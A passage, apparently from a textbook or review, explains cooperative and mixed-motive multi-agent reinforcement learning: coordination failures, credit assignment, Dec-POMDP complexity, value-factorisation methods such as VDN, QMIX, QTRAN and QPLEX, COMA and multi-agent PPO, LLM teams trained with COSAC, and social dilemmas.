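Wang and Sandholm illustrated the problem with three agents that each choose 1, 2 or 3. All of them receive 10 if the three choices are the same, 5 if all three differ, and −20 if exactly two match. Of the 27 joint actions, three give 10, six give 5 and eighteen give −20. When the choices all differ, any agent that switches alone will match one of its teammates, which lowers the reward from 5 to −20. The six joint actions that give 5 are therefore equilibria, as are the three that give 10. Against random teammates, every action averages about −11, so the averages give an agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

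Their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, gets around this by having the agents respond to a simplified copy of the game. Every agent sees the state and all the actions. For each joint action it keeps running estimates of the reward and of where the game goes next, and from these it computes a Q-value. At each step, the agent

1. builds a virtual game for the current state, in which a joint action pays 1 if its Q-value is within a tolerance ε of the highest and 0 otherwise,
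2. draws a random sample from its record of recent joint actions in that state, and finds its own best response to what its teammates did in the sample,
3. plays that response, or occasionally explores instead, and
4. updates its estimates, lowering ε as the data accumulate.

The virtual game removes the penalties that keep agents from switching actions. Suppose the three agents play (1, 2, 3). In the real game, the second agent would cause a loss of 25 by switching to 1. In the virtual game, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 3) both give a reward of 0, so the switch doesn't lower the reward. The third agent's best response is then to play 1 as well, which brings the team to (1, 1, 1). Because the agents draw different samples and break ties at random, they always have some chance of moving one at a time along such a path.

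Random tie-breaking can also move agents away from an optimal joint action they have already reached. For example, suppose two agents receive 1 unless both choose action 2, in which case they receive 0. At (1, 1), either agent can switch alone without lowering the reward, but if both switch, the reward falls to 0. Wang and Sandholm therefore added a bias to an older learning rule, adaptive play, to create biased adaptive play. If an agent's sample of past play contains an optimal joint action, and its teammates' actions throughout the sample fit a single optimal joint action, the agent stops randomising and repeats its own part of the most recent optimal joint action in the sample.

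The tolerance ε allows for noise in the agents' estimates. Suppose the true values of three joint actions are 10, 10 and 5, and an agent estimates them as 9.8, 10.1 and 5.2. With ε at 0.1, the agent would wrongly exclude the first action, and a teammate with different noise might exclude the second. With ε at 6, the agent would count all three as optimal. The tolerance has to shrink to zero, but more slowly than the errors in the estimates, so that from some point on every agent has the correct virtual game.

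Under these conditions, Wang and Sandholm's guarantee of reaching an optimal equilibrium holds whenever the states and actions are finite in number and the rewards are bounded, so the failures in the climbing game are not inevitable. But the proof gives no limit on how long convergence takes, and it requires the agents to try every joint action in every state infinitely often. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice. The number of joint actions can also be large. In an example from Matignon and colleagues, with seven agents and six actions each, a table of joint actions needs 279,936 Q-values per state, while independent learners need 42 between them. The agents must also observe the full state and one another's actions. Teams of robots can rarely do this, which is why Matignon and colleagues chose to study independent learners.

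### Five obstacles for independent learners

Matignon and colleagues sorted the difficulties of independent learners in team games into five:

- Pareto-selection: there are several best equilibria, and a mixture of them is worse, as in the penalty game. A convention can settle the choice, although it may fail with a partner that learned a different one.
- Non-stationarity: each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn.
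- Stochasticity: the game itself is random, so an agent can't tell whether a bad result came from chance or from a teammate.
- Alter-exploration: teammates' experiments disturb what an agent has learned. If each of n agents explores with probability e, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For ten agents that each explore a tenth of the time, this is 65 per cent.
- Shadowed equilibria: a single agent's deviation from a good equilibrium can cost more than any deviation from some other joint action. In the climbing game, one agent can turn 11 or 7 into −30, but it can never push the reward below 0 by leaving (c, c).

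Real problems combine these, and fixing one can worsen another. Distributed Q-learning, for example, assumes that teammates will eventually play their part, so it raises its estimates after good results and never lowers them after bad ones. This works well against shadowed equilibria. But if the middle cell of the climbing game gives 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7, an optimistic agent keeps 14 as its estimate for that action and prefers it to the action that can give 11. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which pairs of agents learned the best joint action, with exploration tuned separately for each method.

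| Learning rule | Climbing game | One random cell | All cells random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Hysteretic Q-learning compromises by lowering its estimates more slowly than it raises them. Recursive FMQ tracks how often an action earns its highest known reward, and is less optimistic about the action when this is rare. It performs best here but only works in single-state games.

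These obstacles also arise in games with several states. In one test, the first agent chose between a safe route worth 7 and a better route on which the two agents then had to pick matching actions. Independent Q-learners took the better route in every trial when there was no penalty for a mismatch, but in only 6 per cent of trials when the penalty was 100. Team size also matters. In an enlarged penalty game with random rewards, independent Q-learners found a best joint action in 98 per cent of trials with three agents and in 6 per cent with four. They succeeded in every trial with up to five agents when the rewards were not random, so the failures came from the combination of random rewards and a larger team.

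### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Even in a team with only one good equilibrium, each agent has to work out how much its action contributed to the shared reward. This is the credit assignment problem. The agents can't solve it from the shared reward alone, because a total of five parcels may mean that one robot delivered all five or that five robots delivered one each. *COSAC* (2026) therefore describes credit under a shared reward as underdetermined.

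An agent can judge an action by comparing the team's reward with and without it, but its teammates add noise to the comparison. Suppose each of ten robots can work or idle, and a working robot delivers a parcel with probability 0.5. If the other nine work, the tenth adds half a parcel to the team's expected reward by working too. Chance variation in the other nine's deliveries alone gives the total a standard deviation of 1.5 parcels. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the robot must try working and idling about 76 times each. In a team of a hundred, it would need about 800 tries of each. If it could see its own deliveries, four of each would be enough.

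The same thing happens in teams of language models, where many messages may precede one final reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that this leaves a weak and noisy signal for each decision, and that dividing credit equally gives a pivotal message the same weight as a routine one.

A team may also end up with a lazy agent, one that contributes little while the others do the work. For example, two robots might share a narrow warehouse, where the first has learned to deliver 10 parcels per episode on its own. If the second robot starts to practise, it delivers 1 parcel but gets in the way, so the first delivers only 7 and the team's total falls to 8. With enough practice, the second could deliver 8 and stay clear enough for the first to deliver 8 too.

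| Second robot | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Idles | 10 |
| Works clumsily | 8 |
| Works skilfully | 16 |

The second robot receives 10 for doing nothing and 8 for its first attempts, so a learner that improves in small steps goes back to idling. Unlike the trap in the climbing game, idling is not an equilibrium, because the second robot could raise the reward to 16 by changing only its own policy. But it can't get there by gradual improvement. The lazy robot also differs from a free-rider, which would save itself effort at the others' expense, because it loses the same 6 points as its teammate.

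*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in both older systems and teams of language models. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists the usual remedies for poor credit assignment, including counterfactual baselines, value factorisation and difference rewards, which reward each agent for its marginal contribution to the team. Better credit assignment removes much of the noise, but it may not prevent laziness. The team earns 8 when the second robot works clumsily and 10 when it idles, so the robot's contribution is 8 − 10 = −2, and an accurate signal still discourages it from practising.

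### Why planning is hard when agents see different things

Agents that share a reward can fail even when they don't have to learn. Suppose a planner knows the whole model in advance and only has to write a policy for each agent, which must then act on its own observations. With two possible observations per step, an agent in a three-step task can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories. If it has two actions, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans for that agent and 16,384 joint plans for two such agents. A fourth step raises the number of joint plans to about a billion, and a fifth to more than 10¹⁸.

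Planning for separate agents is hard partly because there are so many possible plans, and partly because an agent's action after a given history has to suit every history that its partner might have had. A central controller that received both agents' observations would have even more plans to choose from, but it could pick the best action for each situation separately, which separate agents cannot do.

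Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) turned this intuition into a proof in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They started from the puzzle of whether given types of tile can fill an n × n board, under rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. A short description can specify an enormous board. For example, twenty-one binary digits are enough to write an n of about a million, which gives a board of about a trillion squares.

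An earlier paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), contains the simpler version of the construction. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The reward is 0 if the answers could belong to one legal tiling and −1 if they break a rule, for instance by naming different tiles for the same square. A controller that saw both squares would only need to name two compatible tiles. Because each agent sees only its own square, the agents can guarantee a reward of 0 only if both follow the same legal tiling of the entire board. Deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists is therefore as hard as solving the tiling puzzle, which is complete for nondeterministic exponential time.

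In the 2002 paper, Bernstein and colleagues showed that the result holds even for two agents whose observations together reveal the full state. Planning for a single agent that cannot see the state is easier, because it needs only polynomial memory when the task has fewer steps than states. With no limit on the number of steps, planning for a Dec-POMDP is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

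These are worst-case results, and planning is easier for some teams. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose observations together reveal the state and whose actions do not affect one another's movements or observations, so they interact only through the reward. Planning for them is NP-complete, which is still hard, but a planner can check a proposed solution quickly.

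### What a single planner can and cannot do

There is nevertheless an exact way to turn a Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, imagine a planner that works before the agents start. It chooses decision rules, which tell each agent what to do after every history it might have. To plan the next step, it tracks an occupancy state: the probability of every combination of world state and joint history, given the rules chosen so far,

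ξₜ(s, h) = P(sₜ = s, hₜ = h | b₀, δ₀, …, δₜ₋₁),

where b₀ is the initial distribution over states and δ₀, …, δₜ₋₁ are the earlier rules.

As a small example, Garrido-Merchán's two rescuers each receive a private signal about the victim's door that is right 80 per cent of the time. Before they act, the occupancy state has eight entries, one for each combination of door and signals. For the left-hand door, the entry with both signals right has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, the two with one wrong signal have probability 0.08 each, and the one with both wrong has probability 0.02. The four entries for the right-hand door have the same probabilities.

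Once the planner has fixed the rules, it can calculate the next occupancy state exactly, because the probabilities already include all the randomness. The result is a Markov decision process with no chance events, and its best policy gives the best joint policy for the original team. The optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the occupancy state, so the planner can reuse methods developed for a single agent with partial observations. The agents still act separately and don't need to communicate.

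The problem is still large after the reduction. The number of histories grows exponentially with time, and the number of possible rules grows even faster. In Garrido-Merchán's count, three agents with eight possible private observations and four actions have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ joint rules for a single step. The planner also needs the true probabilities of transitions and observations, which a learning agent usually lacks.

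*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for planning by letting the planner choose one agent's rule at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. With n agents, the plan becomes n times as long, but the computation for each choice becomes polynomial in the size of the occupancy state instead of doubly exponential. The occupancy state can still grow exponentially, so this does not contradict the complexity result.

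They tested the method on several standard problems, with an hour of computing time for each. In one, two agents must decide when to open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them and only noisy sounds as evidence of which. Over 10 steps, the planners that used occupancy states scored 15.18, while two kinds of independent learner scored −0.78 and −1.30. Over 100 steps, the new planner scored 170.91 and the better of the two learners scored −165.42. The comparison is unequal because the planners had the model, while the learners had to discover everything by trial and error. Still, it shows that a good joint policy existed for agents that see only their own observations, and that the independent learners did not find it.

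## How do algorithms for team games learn joint value?

Most algorithms for team games give agents more information during training than they will have when they act. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

### Learning together, acting alone

During training, a program collects every agent's observations and actions, and often the simulator's full state. It uses this data to produce a policy for each agent that needs only that agent's own observations. For example, warehouse robots could learn in a simulation that records the position of every robot and parcel, then work in a real warehouse with only their own cameras.

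Pooling the agents' information is not enough. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained a single learner that saw both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions in two-player mazes. It consistently failed on fairly simple tasks, because one agent found a useful policy and the other became "lazy". Later methods mostly use the pooled information to work out what each agent should learn, and let the agents choose their own actions.

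Centralised training requires one designer who can run all the agents together, read their observations and adjust their parameters. Two companies whose robots share a warehouse would rarely allow this. Centralised training also usually involves a single reward shared by all agents. Du and colleagues explain that one critic is enough in that case, but private rewards require a separate critic for each agent. Multi-agent DDPG (2017) has separate critics and can therefore train agents with conflicting interests, but it still needs one party that can see everyone's data.

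### Splitting joint value into a sum

A joint Q-function is awkward to use. It needs a value for every joint action, of which there may be millions, and an agent that knows all of them still can't pick its own action without knowing what the others will do. Value factorisation avoids both problems by learning a small function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each agent, where hᵢ is the agent's own history, and combining these into a joint value Q_tot. The combination has to satisfy one condition:

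argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) ),

where "argmax" means the action with the highest value. In words, if every agent picks the action that its own function ranks highest, the result must be the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max. When it holds, ten agents with five actions each can find the best joint action by comparing 50 numbers. This helps during training too, since each Q-learning update needs the value of the best next action.

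The simplest combination is a sum, Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ. Sunehag and colleagues introduced it as the value-decomposition network, or VDN. The sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so the condition always holds. For each recorded step, the training program

1. computes each agent's Qᵢ for the action it took and adds them up,
2. computes a target, which is the shared reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's best Qᵢ at the next step, and
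3. adjusts all the agents' networks to bring the sum closer to the target.

An agent is not told what share of the reward it earned. If the total reward is regularly higher when it takes a particular action, its Qᵢ for that action rises. Qᵢ need not predict any actual reward, because the agent uses it only to compare its own actions.

In the maze experiments, Sunehag and colleagues found that agents using value decomposition did much better than independent learners or a central controller. Sharing network weights between the agents helped further. Both agents then use the same network, so whatever one learns is available to the other, and a label identifies each agent's role where the roles differ. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) credits VDN with starting the trend towards value factorisation.

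### Where the sum fails

Son and colleagues used a game with one state to show the limits of representing joint value as a sum of the agents' individual values. One agent chooses a row of a table, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| b | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agents try all nine joint actions equally often. The sum with the smallest average squared error estimates each cell's value as its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average. The average is −5.33 for row a and −4 for the other two rows. The columns have the same averages, and the overall average is −4.44. The estimate for the top-left cell is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 ≈ −6.2.

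| Best fit of a sum | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.2 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| b | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| c | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

The agents choose b or c and receive 0 instead of 8. In *QPLEX*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained VDN on this game and obtained the same −6.2 and −4.9. Son and colleagues' version fitted less exactly, with −5.42 in the top-left cell, but its agents also chose a cell worth 0.

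The reason is the same as in the climbing game. Apart from a constant, the fitted Qᵢ of an action is its average reward over the partner's actions, which is also what an independent learner estimates. Action a has the highest average only if the partner plays it more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and a random partner plays it only 33.3 per cent. Once the agents start to prefer b and c, they play action a less often and its average falls further. VDN can separate additive contributions, but it does not prevent relative overgeneralisation.

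A poor fit can also mislead a team that would choose correctly within each state. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which the first agent decides which of two reward tables the team will play next. In one table, every reward is 7. In the other, the reward is 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. The best-fitting sum estimates these three rewards as −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The agents would correctly choose B in the second table, but the first agent compares 6.5 with 7 and picks the first table. The VDN agents did this and received 7 instead of 8.

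### Monotone mixing in QMIX

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, replaces the sum with any function that never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

A mixing network with no negative weights combines the agents' values, so an agent that switches to an action with a higher Qᵢ can never lower Q_tot, and the condition still holds. Other networks compute these weights from the full state, so one agent's choice can matter a lot in some states and very little in others. After training, the designer discards the mixing network and each agent keeps only its own Qᵢ.

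This is enough to represent the table with 0, 1 and 8. If each agent values A at 0 and B at 1, the values add up to 0, 1 or 2. The mixing network can turn these totals into 0, 1 and 8, because a higher total always gives a higher result. In the experiment, QMIX learned the table correctly and its agents received 8.

QMIX still can't represent a game in which an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what the others do at the same moment. In the game from Son and colleagues, a is the best reply to a and the worst reply to b or c. A monotone function must rank a the same way in every column, so it cannot reproduce the payoff table. Their trained network ranked a last. It gave −8.08 to all five cells where either agent plays a, close to their average of −8, and about 0 to the rest, so its agents also missed the payoff of 8. Ranking a first, with 8 for (a, a) and −6 everywhere else, would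 have given a slightly smaller squared error and led the agents to choose (a, a), but training did not produce this solution.

Agents can, however, choose correctly even when their value estimates are wrong. Garrido-Merchán removes action c from the game and shows that a monotone function still cannot represent the remaining payoffs. The best-fitting sum now gives estimates of 0 for (a, a), −4 for a mismatch and −8 for (b, b), each of which is wrong by 8. But (a, a) has the highest estimate, so VDN agents would choose correctly.

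### QTRAN and QPLEX

The game with three actions can satisfy the Individual-Global-Max condition. If each agent values a at 1 and the other actions at 0, both choose a and receive 8. But neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the game's true values, because of the form they impose on Q_tot.

QTRAN learns the joint value Q with an unrestricted network and trains the agents' functions separately. When every agent sees the full state, their sum must satisfy

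Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Q(h, a) for the joint action that the agents prefer, and

Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Q(h, a) for every other joint action.

With partial observations, an extra term corrects for what the agents cannot see. The preferred joint action has the highest sum, and that sum equals its true value. No other joint action's true value exceeds its own sum, so the preferred action must be the best one. For other joint actions, the sum can be very inaccurate. In the trained network, the sum was 8.00 for (a, a), which is correct, but 6.13 for (a, b), where the true reward is −12.

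Son and colleagues also tested a hunting game in which the team received a reward of 1 when at least two predators caught a prey together and a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN kept improving even at the higher penalty.

QTRAN only penalises its networks for breaking the two requirements, so the trained agents may still violate them. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that QTRAN's proofs are often misread as showing that it can represent every joint value function that satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition. They show only that QTRAN itself satisfies the condition.

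QPLEX builds the condition into the network. It splits each agent's function into the value Vᵢ of its best action and an advantage Aᵢ, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. Leaving out a rescaling step, the joint value is

Q_tot(h, a) = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), with every λᵢ above 0.

Every advantage is at most 0 and every weight is positive, so no joint action can have a higher value than one in which all advantages are 0. The weights can depend on the whole joint action, which lets the network represent games that QMIX cannot. In the game above, suppose the Vᵢ add up to 8 and b and c each have an advantage of −1. For (a, b), only the column agent has a negative advantage, and a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. For (b, b), both agents have negative advantages, and weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Wang and colleagues proved that, with large enough networks, QPLEX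 can represent every joint value function that satisfies the condition.

QPLEX and QTRAN both learned the game correctly. But these experiments used data that contained every joint action equally often, so they tested what the networks can represent. Agents that explore for themselves may still try the best joint action too rarely to discover its value.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Another way to measure an agent's contribution is to ask what the team would have received if the agent had acted differently. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's difference reward does this directly:

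Dᵢ(a) = R(a) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as idling, and a₋ᵢ is what the others did. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents can each work or idle, and the team reward depends on who works.

| Agents working | Team reward |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 4 |
| 3 alone | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 11 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 8 |
| All three | 14 |

If all three work, the difference rewards are 14 − 8 = 6 for each of the first two agents and 14 − 11 = 3 for the third. They add up to 15, one more than the team received, because each agent gets full credit for benefits that also needed the others. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Here the Shapley values are 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. But computing them requires knowing the reward for every subset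 of the team, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra agent.

The difference reward subtracts a term that does not depend on the agent's own action. When only one agent switches actions, its difference reward therefore changes by the same amount as the team reward, and Garrido-Merchán proves that the pure Nash equilibria stay the same. Difference rewards make learning less noisy, but they can't free agents stuck at a team reward of 7 in the climbing game. Sunehag and colleagues note that they can also be impractical, because calculating a reward for something that did not happen requires detailed knowledge of the system.

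Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, estimates that reward with a central critic. It compares the action taken with the agent's usual behaviour instead of a fixed default:

Advantageᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of agent i's actions aᵢ′. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

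Suppose each of the three agents works 75 per cent of the time, which gives the team 10.125 on average. In one episode, agent 1 idles while the other two work, and the team receives 8. An ordinary baseline subtracts the average of 10.125 from 8 and gives agent 3 a signal of −2.125, which discourages it from working. COMA's baseline averages over agent 3's possible actions while keeping the other agents' actions fixed, so agent 1's idleness doesn't count against agent 3. With agent 1 idle and agent 2 working, the team receives 8 if agent 3 works and 4 if it idles. The baseline is therefore 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, and agent 3's signal for working is 8 − 7 = +1.

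COMA's critic has to estimate values for joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. COMA also learns only from data produced by its current policies, whereas VDN and QMIX can reuse data from earlier policies.

### Multi-agent PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a single-agent method that limits how far one update can change a policy. With the common limit of 20 per cent, if an action with a probability of 0.30 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.36 does not improve the training objective any further in that update. This prevents a few lucky episodes from changing the policy drastically.

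Multi-agent PPO uses a critic that receives information from all agents, while each agent's policy receives only that agent's observations. The agents usually share one policy network. With a shared reward, every agent's result is compared with the same ordinary baseline, so agent 3 in the example would receive the misleading −2.125. The method relies on many episodes to average out such errors. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Chao Yu et al., 2022) nevertheless reported strong results.

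### The StarCraft challenge

Researchers compared many of these methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on the learning team is controlled by a separate agent that sees only what is within a fixed distance of the unit, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The 14 standard battles have up to 27 learning agents. The agents share a reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning. Researchers report the percentage of battles won.

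Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX had the highest win rate overall. VDN and even independent Q-learners clearly beat COMA, though both COMA and the independent learners did poorly on four of the five easiest battles. QMIX's advantage was greatest on harder battles and in teams with different kinds of unit. A simple script that sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy did relatively badly, so the battles required more than concentrated fire.

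Wang and colleagues later compared methods on 17 battles. QPLEX's average win rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than any other method's. QTRAN came last, although it could represent the right answer and had solved the small games. Wang and colleagues suggest that its agents collected poor data because the actions they individually preferred did not reliably form a good joint action.

These results date from 2020, when several methods already won some of the easier battles almost every time. Benjamin Ellis and colleagues then showed that policies that observed little more than the time step could win some of the original battles. In 2022 they released SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions so that agents have to respond to what they observe. Multi-agent PPO is still in use. For example, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026)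 trains all of its agents with it.

### Teams of language models

A team of language models can also learn from one shared reward. In one experiment in *COSAC* (2026), a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in turn on a programming task. Each had its own trainable weights and read what the earlier agents had written. The only reward was the proportion of tests that the final program passed.

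The simplest approach, MA-GRPO, gives every agent the whole team reward as its learning signal, and the noise that teammates add to that signal grows with team size. C3 isolates one agent's effect by changing its message and rerunning the rest of the process, but this requires extra evaluations. With 12 attempts, four agents and four replays of each step, C3 needs 192 extra evaluations per update.

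COSAC avoids the extra tests by predicting their results:

1. The team makes a batch of attempts, and a program sorts each agent's outputs into a few types.
2. A regression estimates how much each type of output adds to the team reward. In its basic form this is a sum over agents, as in VDN.
3. The later agents write new continuations, and the regression predicts what reward they would earn.
4. Each agent's credit is the predicted reward after its actual output, minus the average prediction over the outputs it might have produced instead.

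Suppose a planner writes detailed and short plans equally often, and the regression assigns them values of 0.3 and 0.1. A good program adds 0.5 and a bad one adds 0.1. The programmer writes a good program 80 per cent of the time after a detailed plan and 40 per cent of the time after a short one, so its expected contribution is 0.42 after a detailed plan and 0.26 after a short one. A detailed plan gets 0.1 of credit directly, because its value of 0.3 is 0.1 above the planner's average. It gets another 0.08 for its effect on the programmer, because 0.42 is 0.08 above the programmer's average of 0.34, which brings its total credit to 0.18.

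On the programming tasks, COSAC's average reward during training was 0.948, against 0.867 for MA-GRPO. Its shortfall from a perfect score was therefore 61 per cent smaller. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 per cent of the gain, and without that task the shortfall was 24 per cent smaller. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the benefit was mainly faster learning.

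In a second experiment, four small models answered science questions in turn and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. COSAC's shortfall was 17 per cent smaller than that of the best alternative. When the reward depended only on individual correctness, MA-GRPO had a slightly higher final score than COSAC, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both experiments measured rewards on the training tasks, so they do not show how well the teams would handle new tasks.

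Tests on simpler games suggest that careful credit assignment is more worthwhile when there are more agents. With two agents, MA-GRPO did slightly better than COSAC, but with ten, COSAC's losses were 18 per cent lower. Like VDN, COSAC can also go wrong because it relies on a sum of separate terms for each agent. In a game where the reward depended on whether two agents' actions matched in parity, basic COSAC did worse than MA-GRPO. It did better once the regression included a term for every pair of actions.

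### What breaks when rewards differ

The table shows why methods built for a shared reward do not carry over to agents with separate rewards. Its examples use the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before.

| Method | What breaks |
|---|---|
| VDN | There is no single reward for the sum to fit. If the designer supplies a total, the agents learn to serve that total instead of their own rewards. |
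| QMIX | One agent's gain can lower the total. Defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's reward from 3 to 5 but cuts the total from 6 to 5. |
| QTRAN and QPLEX | Individually best actions no longer form the best joint action. Both agents prefer to defect, which gives a total of 2 instead of 6. A more flexible network cannot change this. |
| Difference rewards | They pay an agent for helping the team, so the designer must be able to replace the agent's own reward. |
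| COMA | Each agent needs its own critic. The baseline then shows how an action affects that agent's reward and leaves out the harm to others. |
| Multi-agent PPO | It can run with a separate value estimate for each agent, but each agent then improves only its own return. |
| COSAC | Each agent needs its own regression, and an early agent earns credit for steering later agents towards its own goal. |

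Even a small difference in rewards can stop agents from cooperating. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* reports an experiment with two chefs in the video game Overcooked. A counter separates the chefs, and only one can reach the ingredients, so that chef has to pass them to the other. The chefs always shared equally in the reward for delivering soup. They also received small rewards for useful steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot.

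When the chefs split these small rewards equally, multi-agent PPO reached an average return of 65.6. When each small reward went only to the chef who performed the step, the return fell to 0.4, although every step still earned the team the same total. In a second comparison with a better set of small rewards, giving the cook the supplier's share of the reward for each placed ingredient again reduced the return to 0.4. The supplier stopped passing useful ingredients across the counter, and the number placed per episode fell from 13.8 to 2.1.

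## Why do learners with separate rewards leave each other worse off?

Learners with separate rewards can leave each other worse off even when each learns well. An action that benefits one agent may harm the others more than it helps that agent, and if every agent takes it, they all do worse than if none had. In the simplest cases, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect.

### Greed and fear

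Four payoffs describe such a game:

- R, the reward each player gets if both cooperate
- P, the punishment each gets if both defect
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector

Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both

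The third condition excludes games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, T is 5 and S is 0, so turn-taking gives each player an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If T were 7, turn-taking would give 3.5.

| | R | T | P | S | Motive to defect | Equilibria without randomising |
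|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Fear | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed | One cooperates and the other defects |

In the stag hunt, a hunter who is sure that the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. When the hunters fail to cooperate, the failure resembles those in team games, where agents avoid a good joint action because a mismatch lowers their reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and can either swerve (cooperate) or drive on (defect). Each wants the other to swerve, and both get 0 if neither does.

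Many mixed-motive games are not dilemmas. If R is 3, T is 2, S is 1 and P is 0, the players' interests conflict over who gets 2 and who gets 1, but each does best by cooperating whatever the other does. Likewise, in the football team with a small goal bonus, passing is still the best choice for the player with the ball. When Holmes and Moriarty both want to meet but prefer different stations, their problem is to agree on one, and choosing either station doesn't count as defection.

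### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when its members each pursue their own reward. It is the highest possible social welfare divided by the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this ratio in 1999. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, the ratio is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8/6 ≈ 1.33 in the stag hunt. In the worst equilibrium of Chicken, each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability and expects a payoff of 2, so the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5.

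The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is always 1 in a team game with positive value, because the best joint policy is an equilibrium. It is also 1 in the stag hunt, but it is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. Better coordination could therefore remove the whole loss in a team game or a stag hunt, but removing it in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the game, such as the rewards or the chance that the players meet again.

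Both ratios depend on the units of each player's rewards, as any sum does. They also describe equilibria, which learning agents may never reach.

### From single moves to policies

In a matrix game, a player cooperates by choosing the action labelled "cooperate". A fishing crew cooperates, to a greater or lesser degree, through a series of decisions about where to go, how much to catch and when to stop. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied such labels to whole policies rather than single actions.

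The definition of a sequential social dilemma starts with a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies below one threshold form the cooperative set, those above a higher threshold form the defecting set, and those in between belong to neither. The four payoffs are then long-run values. For example, T is the value to a defecting agent when its co-player follows a cooperative policy. A Markov game with these two sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma if the four values satisfy the dilemma conditions from some starting state.

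Nobody can calculate these values by hand for a game with moving characters and partial views, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by simulation. They

1. trained agents under conditions that produced mild behaviour and under conditions that produced aggressive behaviour,
2. drew policies from the two groups and paired them in every combination,
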